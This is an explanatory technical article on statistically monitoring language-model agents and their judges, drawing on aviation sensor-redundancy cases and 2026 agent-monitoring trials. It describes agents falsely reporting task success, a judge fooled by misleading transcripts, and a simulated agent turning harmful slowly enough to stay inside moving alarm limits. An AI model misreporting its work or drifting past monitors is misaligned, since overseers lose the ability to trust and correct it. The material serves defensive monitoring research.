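Rerunning a test designed for a single use can raise false alarms far more often than the test's stated rate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied pipelines in which a language model judges another system's output and people check whether the judge has changed. A common check compares recent judgements with human labels, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and repeats the test whenever a new judgement arrives. This check raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

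An *e-process* allows any number of looks. It is a running score E(k) that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If nothing is faulty, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment anyone decides to stop, even if that decision depends on the score. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, relies on the main consequence, known as Ville's inequality:

P(E(k) ≥ 1/α at any time k) ≤ α

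If the harness raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that is fair or unfavorable. The gambler's chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play.

Wald's ratio Λ is an e-process. Each healthy batch multiplies it by exp(0.05(r − 2.5)), a factor that averages exactly 1 when r has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. For α = 5%, the alarm limit is 20, close to Wald's upper limit of 18. Without a lower limit, the harness never declares the run healthy and can keep monitoring it.

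This suits agents because nobody knows in advance whether a task will take 12 steps or 400. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent when a verifier, such as another language model, scores each step. The statistic is the probability of the scores so far if the run will fail, divided by their probability if it will succeed. If both distributions were known exactly, setting the limit at 1/α would require no further data.

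In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs and set the limit from the highest values the statistic reached in a separate set of successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which now holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration runs, but the lower limit can catch more failures. If δ is the tolerated chance that calibration produces a limit with a false-alarm rate above α, the method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs. For α = δ = 5%, that is 59 runs, and the overall chance of a false alarm can be as high as α + δ, or 10%.

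The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the verifier's scores look the same in failed and successful runs, the alarm will rarely sound in either, and no choice of limit will distinguish them.

A plain e-process, like Wald's test, is slow to detect late faults. After 40 healthy batches, a typical value of Λ is about 0.007. Λ would then take around 64 faulty batches to reach 20, but the migration has only 60 left. *E-detectors* (2022) describes starting a new e-process at every reading and combining them, much as CUSUM does. Adding them controls the average run length, so false alarms again accumulate over time. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm, over a run of any length, makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the fault's start time.

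In the migration, detection takes much longer if the harness divides its 5% equally among 100 possible starting batches. The e-process that starts at batch 41 must then reach 2,000 on its own instead of 20, which takes about 61 batches instead of 24, although contributions from neighbouring starts shorten the wait somewhat. CUSUM is better for a job of known length in which a fault may begin at any time. An e-process is more useful when the length is unknown and any fault is present from the start, as when an agent has misread its task.

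### Why half the alarms can be false

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are true. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs,

- 50 faulty runs × 0.90 = 45 true alarms
- 950 healthy runs × 0.05 = 47.5 false alarms

Suppose 5% of runs have a faulty monitor, and the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 5% of the others. Before an alarm, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. An alarm is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely in a faulty run, so it raises the odds to 18 to 19, and about 51% of alarms are false. When an e-process reaches 20, the probability of a fault likewise depends on how common faults are, so reaching 20 does not by itself make a fault 95% likely.

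| Share of runs that are faulty | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 71% | 98% |

The last row uses the proportion of AppWorld agents' success reports that were false. The same monitor would be very reliable on those agents, but its false alarms would be a nuisance on a system that rarely fails.

One remedy is to require more evidence before raising an alarm. If 5% of runs are faulty, the likelihood ratio must reach 171 instead of 18 for an alarm to be right 90% of the time. In the migration, the log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.125 per batch, so reaching the higher threshold takes about 18 more batches and loses 90 more records.

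A follow-up check can take less work. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it confirms 40.5 of the 45 true alarms and only 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones. About 94% of confirmed alarms are then true, but the two checks together find 81% of the faults instead of 90%. If the errors weren't independent, the second check would confirm more false alarms. In the migration, an alarm could trigger the search for missing identifiers if the agent has permission to run it.

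Silence is more informative than an alarm in this example. Only 5 of the 907.5 runs without an alarm are faulty, or about 0.6%.

### Where the normal baseline comes from

The calculations for the migration assume that healthy residuals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The mean follows from the balance of records, which holds whichever model runs the agent. The standard deviation comes from past observations of the table, which can go out of date. If the other programs become busier and the standard deviation rises to 12, the threshold of 30 gives a false alarm every 161 batches on average instead of every 741, and CUSUM gives one every 252 instead of every 737.

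Many monitors have no such balance and must take even the average from past runs. For example, a harness may have records only of how many steps a task usually takes or what scores a verifier usually gives. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) reviews this problem for deployed systems. Interactions depend on one another because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the context. A sound baseline must therefore describe the distribution of the next score given the history, instead of treating past scores as if their order didn't matter.

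The baseline can change because of a new model version, different prompts, an updated tool or a new policy on refusals, even if the agent works as well as before. Xie recommends estimating normal behaviour, testing for lasting departures from it, and treating an alarm as a possible reason to suspend the old guarantees until someone has rebuilt them under the new conditions. The article does not test this approach. Rebuilding the guarantees for a monitor like E-valuator would require at least 59 new successful runs after each such change.

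Updating the baseline continuously avoids that work but can miss a fault that develops slowly. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that learned from one another while the right answers to some questions changed. Limits fixed during an early period caused repeated false alarms as the agents' normal behaviour changed. Limits based on the previous 200 steps mostly avoided this, but they also adjusted to an agent that turned harmful slowly enough to stay within them.

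A moving baseline can hide an ordinary fault in the same way. Suppose the migration harness measures each residual against the average of the previous 20. A loss of 5 records per batch stands out at first, but after 20 faulty batches the average has shifted by the same amount and the loss no longer shows. On average, the fault adds at most about 14 to the CUSUM before the sum starts to fall, far short of the limit of 80.

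Li offers a way to tell whether the judge or the system it judges has changed. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of examples, which the current judge then rescores at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the labels. One e-process tracks this gap while others track the system's ordinary output. If both kinds raise an alarm close together, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge, because its scores can no longer be used to assess the system.

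When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also distorted the scores of ordinary output, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The harness must rescore the fixed examples often enough that their alarm is raised before, or soon after, the alarm for ordinary output. Otherwise, it will report a change in the judge as a decline in the system.

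## Voting among monitors and finding the one that is wrong

An alarm shows that a harness's sources disagree, but the harness still has to determine which one to rely on. It can take a vote among three or more sources, but with only two it needs another relation that correct sources should satisfy and that one of the two violates. Either method can pick the wrong source when several are wrong for the same reason.

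### Majority and middle value

Majority voting suits yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose three monitors judge whether a task is finished, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Three monitors with 10% error rates therefore give a verdict with a 2.8% error rate.

When monitors report numbers, engineers often use middle-value selection. Suppose three monitors count 9,990, 10,000 and 0 records, the last because a query timed out and the script filled in a zero. The average is 6,663, which is far from every reading. The middle value is 9,990. When only one of three readings is faulty, the middle value always falls within the range of the two sound ones, however large the error.

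*Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment* (Mulcare, Downing and Smith, 1988) describes a flight control system that votes among two to four sensors by selecting the low median, which for an even number of readings is the lower of the middle two. The system compares every sensor with the selected value and rejects one only if the difference is large enough and lasts long enough, because working sensors also disagree briefly. A harness with two progress counts could likewise act on the lower one, which guards against false success but sometimes causes unnecessary work.

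### When errors have a shared cause

The figure of 2.8% depends on independence. A *common-cause fault* is a single cause that makes several supposedly separate sensors err together, such as a misleading tool response that all three monitors read. Suppose such causes account for 30% of each monitor's errors. All three are then wrong together in 3% of cases. In the other 97%, each errs independently with probability q = 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is wrong with probability

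0.03 + 0.97 × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] ≈ 0.044

| Monitors | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

Adding monitors can't take the error below 3%, because the shared cause makes them all wrong at once. A stricter rule, under which the loop stops only when all three monitors agree that the task is finished, doesn't help either. It would let through 0.1% of unfinished work if the errors were independent, but with the shared cause it lets through about 3%. It also rejects finished work 23% of the time.

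A common summary of this effect is the effective number of votes. If n monitors have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the errors has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. That is the variance an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent monitors would have. In the example, ρ is 0.28, so nine monitors are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.28), or about 2.8 independent ones. Their error rate of 3.02% is indeed close to the 2.8% of three independent monitors. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 3.6 here.

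A harness designer can estimate ρ, the correlation between two monitors' errors, from runs whose outcome is known. Suppose each monitor is wrong on 100 runs out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 runs. If both are wrong on 35, then ρ = (0.035 − 0.1²)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.28. The monitors' separate error rates are not enough to calculate this overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

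Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate people write the same program. The idea, called N-version programming, came from hardware, where duplicate parts often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to design faults in software.

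Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To be accepted, each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

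Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together twice.

Some pairs of programs failed on almost all the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

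The mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements, and checked for only one. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

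The result concerns one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that voting among programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. After supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

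### Two frozen sensors against a working one

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. The wing stalls if it meets the air at too steep an angle, so the flight computers use the readings to keep the pilots from reaching that angle.

In November 2008, workers in Perpignan, France, rinsed an A320 without protecting its sensors, and water entered two of them. Three days later, the aircraft took off on a check flight at the end of its lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. Albright, a flight safety writer who reproduces the bureau's findings, gives their readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal for cruising flight. The two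 sensors stuck at nearly the same time and angle, and the monitoring system gave no warning of the blockage.

The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to check that the stall protections would activate, although the Airbus manual for such checks specified 14,000 feet. With two sensors frozen, the protections could not activate, and the limit speeds on the pilots' displays fell in proportion to the airspeed. The third sensor still worked and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning. All seven people on board died. The frozen sensors were one of several causes, which also included the crew's improvising the test and never correcting the position of the horizontal stabiliser.

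Other evidence of the fault was available in the cockpit. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. When the two results diverged, the cockpit displayed a message to check the gross weight, but nobody noticed it. This comparison was a form of analytic redundancy, and it didn't depend on the third vane's reading.

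An A321's flight computers rejected its third sensor in a later incident over northern Spain, though the findings on Perpignan do not describe this happening there. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, explains the rule in its *Interim Report* (2015). The computers average the angles from all three sensors and reject any sensor that differs from the average by more than a threshold. They use only sensors 1 and 2 unless they have rejected one of them.

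If sensors 1 and 2 both freeze at angle a and the working sensor reads t, the average of the three readings is (2a + t)/3. The working sensor differs from this average by two-thirds of |t − a| and each frozen sensor by one-third, so the working sensor is the first to cross any threshold.

Sensors 1 and 2 had frozen at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. This did no harm until the aircraft accelerated, because the angle at which the protection activates decreases with speed. Once that angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees and the co-pilot had disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute into the event, the computers rejected the third sensor.

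The crew kept the aircraft level by pulling back continuously on the control stick. They first switched off the air-data unit for the working sensor, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then checked the individual readings and suggested that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off the air-data unit for one of those sensors, the protection shut down and the controls behaved normally again.

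An agent harness could check each source separately for stuck readings before taking a vote. A vane that never moves while an aircraft climbs and turns is suspicious whatever the other vanes read, and so is a row count that stays the same through ten successful writes.

### Language models as voters

Language models that judge the same run usually read the same transcript, so one misleading entry can fool all of them. In Sheng and colleagues' migration-approval cases, eight of the 14 combinations of agent and model always approved the unready database. A majority vote would therefore have approved it too, even though Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Shared errors are probably less common in ordinary work, because these cases were built to mislead and several combinations shared a model or agent software.

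Shared errors can also come from the models themselves. Three judges in Advani's test favoured confident wording, so a vote among them would preserve that bias. In the EnvSimBench tests, three models wrongly predicted that a tool would reject valid latitudes, and the tool's code does not explain why they agreed.

### Giving better verifiers more weight

A simple majority vote gives every monitor equal weight, which can make the group less accurate than its best member. Suppose one monitor is wrong 10% of the time and two others are each wrong 30% of the time, all independently. The majority is wrong in 13.2% of cases, so the harness would make fewer errors by relying on the first monitor alone.

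If a finished and an unfinished task are equally likely beforehand, and a verifier with error rate p errs equally often on both, its verdict should have the weight

w = ln[(1 − p)/p]

The harness adds the weights on each side and follows the larger total. In this example the weights are 2.2, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weaker verifiers, with a combined weight of 1.7, can never override the best one. Four verifiers with a weight of 0.85 each can override it, but only when all four disagree with it. With these five verifiers, the weighted vote is wrong in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11% for a simple majority.

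Calculating the weights normally takes labelled runs. Without labels, a harness can sometimes infer accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Let m be the rate at which two verifiers agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If the errors of A, B and C are independent and each verifier is better than chance, then

2 × (accuracy of A) − 1 = √(m_AB × m_AC / m_BC)

If verifier A is 90% accurate and B and C are each 70% accurate, A agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and B and C agree 58% of the time. The three values of m are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The formula gives √0.64 = 0.8, which correctly puts A's accuracy at 90%.

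If B and C are as accurate as before but make so many of the same mistakes that they agree 80% of the time, m_BC is 0.6, and the formula estimates A's accuracy at 71% and that of B and C at 89%. Their shared errors raise their estimated accuracy, so the best verifier, A, gets the smallest weight, much as the A321's computers favoured the two frozen vanes. A modest set of labelled runs would reveal the mistake.

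### Two sensors and a physical relation

A third copy of a sensor is an expensive way to break ties. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978), in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, observed that the third copy is mainly useful for voting and adds little while everything works. They designed a system for the F-8, a NASA research aircraft whose computers carried out the pilot's commands electronically. The system used two sensors of each type and took the third vote from a physical relation to the aircraft's other instruments.

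The work led to a flight-test programme. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital*, describes an algorithm that monitored ten pairs of instruments every 0.06 seconds and separated detection from isolation.

For detection, the algorithm used only the difference between the two sensors in a pair. The designers chose a size B for the smallest error worth isolating, for example 0.035 radians per second (2 degrees per second) for the gyroscopes that measure pitch rate. The algorithm detected a fault when the average difference over the last N samples exceeded three-quarters of B. If each sensor's noise has standard deviation σ, the noise in that average has standard deviation σ√(2/N). To limit the chance of an alarm at an error of B/2 to 1 in 10,000, the designers set

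B/4 = 3.65 σ √(2/N), which gives N ≈ 426 (σ/B)².

Four samples are enough when the noise is a tenth the size of B. The sign of the difference also narrows the search, because if sensor 1 reads higher than sensor 2, either sensor 1 is too high or sensor 2 is too low.

For isolation, the algorithm calculated what each suspect sensor should read from other instruments. It used four kinds of relation:

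- turning rates from the gyroscopes and changes in the aircraft's measured attitude
- accelerations and changes in airspeed
- accelerations and the forces that aerodynamic theory predicts
- vertical acceleration and changes in altitude

The residual γ for each suspect is its reading, or the running total of its readings, minus the calculated value. A standard Wald test would compare a mean residual of μ, the effect of an error of size B, with a mean of zero. The aircraft's relations were never exact, however, so a small lasting model error could eventually convict a healthy sensor. Deckert's modified test subtracts an allowance E(k) for the worst model error at each moment. For a positive μ, the evidence against a sensor is

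Λ(n) = Σ (μ/σ²) [γ(k) − μ/2 − E(k)]

Without E, this is the sum from the previous section, where μ was 5 and σ was 10. The algorithm declared a sensor conditionally failed when Λ rose above zero and unconditionally failed when Λ passed 9.2, a limit derived from misclassification rates of 1 in 10,000. It required evidence against the sensor itself, so a healthy-looking partner was not enough to declare a sensor failed.

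If the allowance is too large, the test may never reach a decision. When the model error opposes the fault, a failed sensor's residual may be only μ − E. Each term in brackets is then μ/2 − 2E, which is positive only if E is less than a quarter of μ. The algorithm therefore had time limits for several of its tests, after which it stopped treating the sensor as suspect and went back to comparing the pair.

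In one flight test, the software added an error of 0.053 radians per second to one pitch gyroscope and a slight misalignment to the other, healthy one. As the aircraft rolled, the misalignment pushed the healthy gyroscope's residual in the direction that suggested a fault, but the residual stayed within the allowance, so Λ for that gyroscope never rose above zero. The algorithm identified the faulty gyroscope unconditionally after 22 samples, or 1.3 seconds.

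### What the F-8 flights found

NASA flew an early version of the algorithm seven times in 1979 and 1980, and a revised version six times in 1980 and 1981. The algorithm ran alongside the existing flight software without controlling the aircraft. In near-level flight, it isolated simulated errors of 1.5 B in the following average times.

| Sensor | Average time to isolate |
|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 s |
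| Roll-rate gyroscope | 0.5 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.5 s |
| Pitch-rate gyroscope | 0.9 s |
| Normal (up-and-down) accelerometer | 6.5 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 7.3 s |

The last two took longest because their relation compares acceleration with changes in airspeed, and a gust can also change airspeed. The allowance had to cover strong wind shear even on calm days, and Deckert suggests reducing it whenever a separate estimate shows little turbulence.

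Two real failures occurred while the early version was flying. In one, an electrical part in an angle-of-attack vane broke, and the algorithm identified the vane 24 seconds before the existing software detected any fault. In the other, one of the flight computers failed and the readings from the first sensor in every pair jumped to their limit. The algorithm rejected all of those readings within 1.3 seconds.

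With a deliberate 10% error in the aerodynamic model, the algorithm sometimes did not identify which vane had failed, but it never identified the wrong one.

In the last three flights, the algorithm had trouble isolating one type of simulated error in the normal accelerometer, but only in tight turns. After long analysis, the engineers traced the trouble to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both read 0.05 too low. They shared the error because they drew air through the same pressure orifices, and the algorithm used their reading to check the accelerometer. When the engineers removed the Mach error from the recorded data and reran the algorithm, it isolated the accelerometer fault without difficulty.

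An error of 0.05 was the size that the designers had chosen to isolate in a Mach meter. The paired comparison could not detect it because both meters had the same error, so the difference between their readings was zero. Deckert and colleagues had anticipated this type of fault in 1978, when they proposed running the physical checks periodically even while both sensors agreed. But the flown version started its isolation tests only after a disagreement.

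The programme involved about nine hours of flight, which Deckert considers too little to estimate rates of false and missed alarms. Tuning also took painstaking analysis of recordings from this one aircraft, and Deckert calls a similar effort impractical for a whole fleet. Deckert thought that deciding whether a lasting residual comes from a failed sensor or an imperfect model mattered far more than choosing the best statistical test.

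An observer can provide the third vote in the same way. In the system Mulcare and colleagues describe, ordinary voting continues until only two sensors of a type remain and they disagree. The observer then decides between them. They designed it so that its estimate of a quantity never depends directly on that quantity's own sensor, which might be the faulty one. They calculated that this would improve the reliability of a system with paired sensors by three orders of magnitude. The method assumes that only one sensor fails at a time, so the calculation does not cover a case like the Mach meters.

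### Fault signatures

With several residuals, the pattern of alarms can reveal which component is wrong. Engineers list the patterns in a *fault-signature table*, with one row for each fault and one column for each residual. If two faults have the same row, engineers can use the residuals to detect that a fault occurred, but not to tell which of the two it was.

In this example, an agent's harness has three sources of information about progress: the agent's self-report, a separate evaluator that reads the transcript, and a query that counts the stored records. The first three columns compare these sources in pairs. The last column shows whether the same query finds a test record that the harness has written to the same database.

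| What is wrong | Self-report and evaluator | Self-report and query | Evaluator and query | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | agree | agree | agree | found |
| Self-report | differ | differ | agree | found |
| Evaluator | differ | agree | differ | found |
| Query, because it reads an out-of-date copy | agree | differ | differ | missing |
| Self-report and evaluator, with the same error | agree | differ | differ | found |
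| All three, with the same error | agree | agree | agree | found |

Without the test record, a faulty query looks the same as an error that the agent and the evaluator share. In the migration, for example, the self-report is 10,000, the evaluator also gets 10,000 from the acknowledgements, and an exact query of the stored records returns 9,700. Majority voting and middle-value selection both give 10,000.

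Error rates can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent and the evaluator are each wrong 10% of the time and both wrong 3.5% of the time, as in the earlier example, while the query is wrong independently 1% of the time. If these are yes-or-no verdicts and the query alone disagrees, the chance that

- both text-based verdicts are wrong and the query is right is 0.035 × 0.99 = 3.5%
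- both text-based verdicts are right and the query is wrong is 0.835 × 0.01 = 0.8%

The query is therefore right in about four out of five such disagreements, although it is outvoted two to one. If it were also wrong 10% of the time, it would be right in only 27% of them.

The test record exposes a lagging copy but not every fault in the query. For example, a query that counts each record twice would still find the test record. The bottom row of the table shows the same pattern as a healthy system, so the harness needs a source that does not share the error to tell the two apart.

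A *bank of observers* produces signatures for systems that change over time. In one common design, each observer omits a different sensor and uses all the others. If a sensor fails, the observers that use it develop large innovations, while the innovations of the one that omits it stay small. This works only if the remaining sensors still determine the state.

The observers can also run in different places. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Doostmohammadian and Rabiee, 2026) describes automated cars that share estimates of where nearby human-driven cars are. Each automated car checks its own sensor against the resulting estimate, without a central computer, and a large residual suggests that its sensor is faulty. The design assumes that at least one trustworthy sensor observes each human-driven car.

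### Sources that differ in kind

Two sources are more likely to fail separately if they get their evidence in different ways. An agent harness has three main kinds of source besides the self-report.

| Source | What it reads | How it can share the agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| State query | The stored data | The agent wrote the query and misunderstood the task |
| Text reader | The transcript or final report | A tool response in the transcript is false or incomplete |
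| Activation probe | Numbers inside the agent's model as it runs | The model itself has the wrong picture of the world |

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that appears when the model makes a statement it represents as false. A probe for that pattern might catch an agent that reports a complete review while representing the review as unfinished. It won't catch an agent that has accepted a false acknowledgement, because that agent doesn't represent its report as false.

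The label on a source can be misleading. If the agent wrote the test suite, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the work, even though running them looks like a state query. Two database queries can read the same lagging copy, just as the F-8's Mach meters used the same orifices. For each pair of sources, the designer can trace the readings back towards the world state and note where the paths join. An error at or before that point can reach both readings.

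A monitor with a different kind of evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. Anthropic's application-building harness had a separate evaluator with its own browser, but early versions of the evaluator found real bugs and still approved the work.

More sensors would not have corrected that error, because it arose when the evaluator turned the evidence into a verdict. Besides using a stricter prompt, a harness can let the evaluator gather evidence but apply a fixed rule that blocks completion whenever a required check fails. Such a rule is no help in deciding whether a design is attractive or an essay is persuasive, but it prevents the evaluator from dismissing a failed database check as unimportant.

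## Trials on language-model agents

Engineers developed most of these methods for aircraft and industrial plants. In 2026, several researchers tried them, or similar ones, on language-model agents. The broadest trial is Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which compares a statistical monitor with a set of exact checks. It covers 2,823 runs by agents built on small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper's introduction, 770 of these runs were by live agents with real tools, but a later section describes all of them that way.

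### Learning what a healthy run looks like

Dubey's statistical monitor works much like an observer. At each step it predicts the next step's telemetry, the measurements a harness can record without access to the model's internals. The telemetry has three channels: the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether the call returned an error.

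The predictor is an echo-state network, a recurrent neural network with random, fixed internal connections. Dubey fits only the output weights, using only healthy runs, and the fitting takes 1.7 seconds. The residual is the prediction error divided by its usual size on healthy runs. Each channel has its own CUSUM, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three sums passes a limit. Averaging the channels would hide a shift in the model's uncertainty, which accounts for only 4 of the 43 numbers in the basic telemetry.

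Dubey measured detection by injecting faults into the runs at known steps. The table gives the range of detection rates across up to nine sets of runs.

| Injected fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| The agent abruptly switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
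| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detected changes in what the agent did much better than errors in what it read. Adding a channel that compares each tool result with the query and checks the result's format raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%. The same weakness appeared on ATBench, other researchers' benchmark of unsafe agent runs. The monitor detected 51% of the runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information, the category closest to a false report of success.

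The network also needs time to accumulate evidence. When at most three steps remained after the fault began, its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor that scores each step separately. When at least nine steps remained, the difference was 40 points.

Dubey also tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on some of the runs. It caught 55% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It detected every abrupt change of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases on the same runs. The two tend to miss different faults, so they would complement each other.

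### Where the predictions stop working

The baseline did not carry over from one model to another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and fault-injection plan. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

No monitor that relied on step-by-step surprise detected slow drift. This is probably because the network predicts each step from the steps just before it, so its predictions shift along with a gradual change of goal. Comparing the whole run with itself did detect slow drift, but only weakly.

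A plausible but wrong value is even harder to detect. If a tool returns a price of $240 instead of $420, the agent's text, uncertainty and action all look normal. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect such an error from telemetry alone, and that the harness needs an outside reference.

The monitor also did poorly on failures that nobody had injected. Dubey raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.9 and ran 30 tasks. Eleven runs failed. Seven ended without an answer, three contained made-up counts, and one mixed retrieved facts with unsupported ones. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts and ranked the failures no better than chance. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven missing answers without a false alarm.

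### Exact checks on the same runs

Dubey then wrote three checks that need no statistical baseline:

- recompute the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received
- confirm that the agent made every call the task required
- confirm that each tool result has a form that the tool can return

The first two went head to head with the statistical monitor on the same runs.

| | Totals check | Totals and required calls | Statistical monitor |
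|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, usual temperature | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| False alarms, usual temperature | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in the runs at the usual temperature, so those results are not an independent test. A later set of 120 runs on new tasks, with the checks unchanged, was independent. In those runs, the totals check caught 54% of the failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

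The same checks caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B, with no false alarms in the 10 healthy runs. They needed no adjustment because the relation between a total and its parts doesn't depend on the model.

The third check, which examines the form of tool results, raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of those with loops, but none of the runs with other injected faults. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the start of the fault.

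These tasks suit exact checks unusually well because each ends in a number that follows from the tool results, and the required tool calls are known in advance. Of the 56 failures in the later set, 36 were arithmetic errors, which recomputation will find if all the inputs are present. The four failures that the checks missed all involved hallucinated content. A harness could recompute much less of an agent's work if the task were to write a market report.

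The checks also rely on the tool results being accurate. In the migration example, all three would pass, and the statistical monitor would probably not raise an alarm either, because the acknowledgements look the same before and after batch 41.

### How an agent can look stable on wrong evidence

Barak Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, applied the idea of an innovation more literally. The trial used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The agent searched for passages over 30 steps and kept its internal state as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a text. The agent used this state to predict what the next passage would contain.

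The innovation was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and retrieved embeddings. The detector squared the innovation, scaled it by its normal size and averaged it over three steps. It raised an alarm when the average passed its 95th percentile in normal runs.

From step 5 onwards, the search tool used a query from a different question, so it returned genuine passages about the wrong subject. The detector raised an alarm in 79% of 120 runs, after an average delay of 7.8 steps. A controller then tried to recover by using a fallback tool, changing how strongly new passages affected the state, and moving the state back towards an earlier one. The controller succeeded in 3% of the detected cases, about three runs.

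An agent without the controller looked more stable. Its innovations shrank although every new passage was still about the wrong subject, because each passage pulled the state towards that subject and made the next one less surprising. A high-gain observer hides a fault in this way. With a normal gain of 0.35, each update closes 35% of the gap between the state and a steady stream of similar passages, so only 12% of the gap remains after five updates. The state then closely matches the passages, although neither has much to do with the question.

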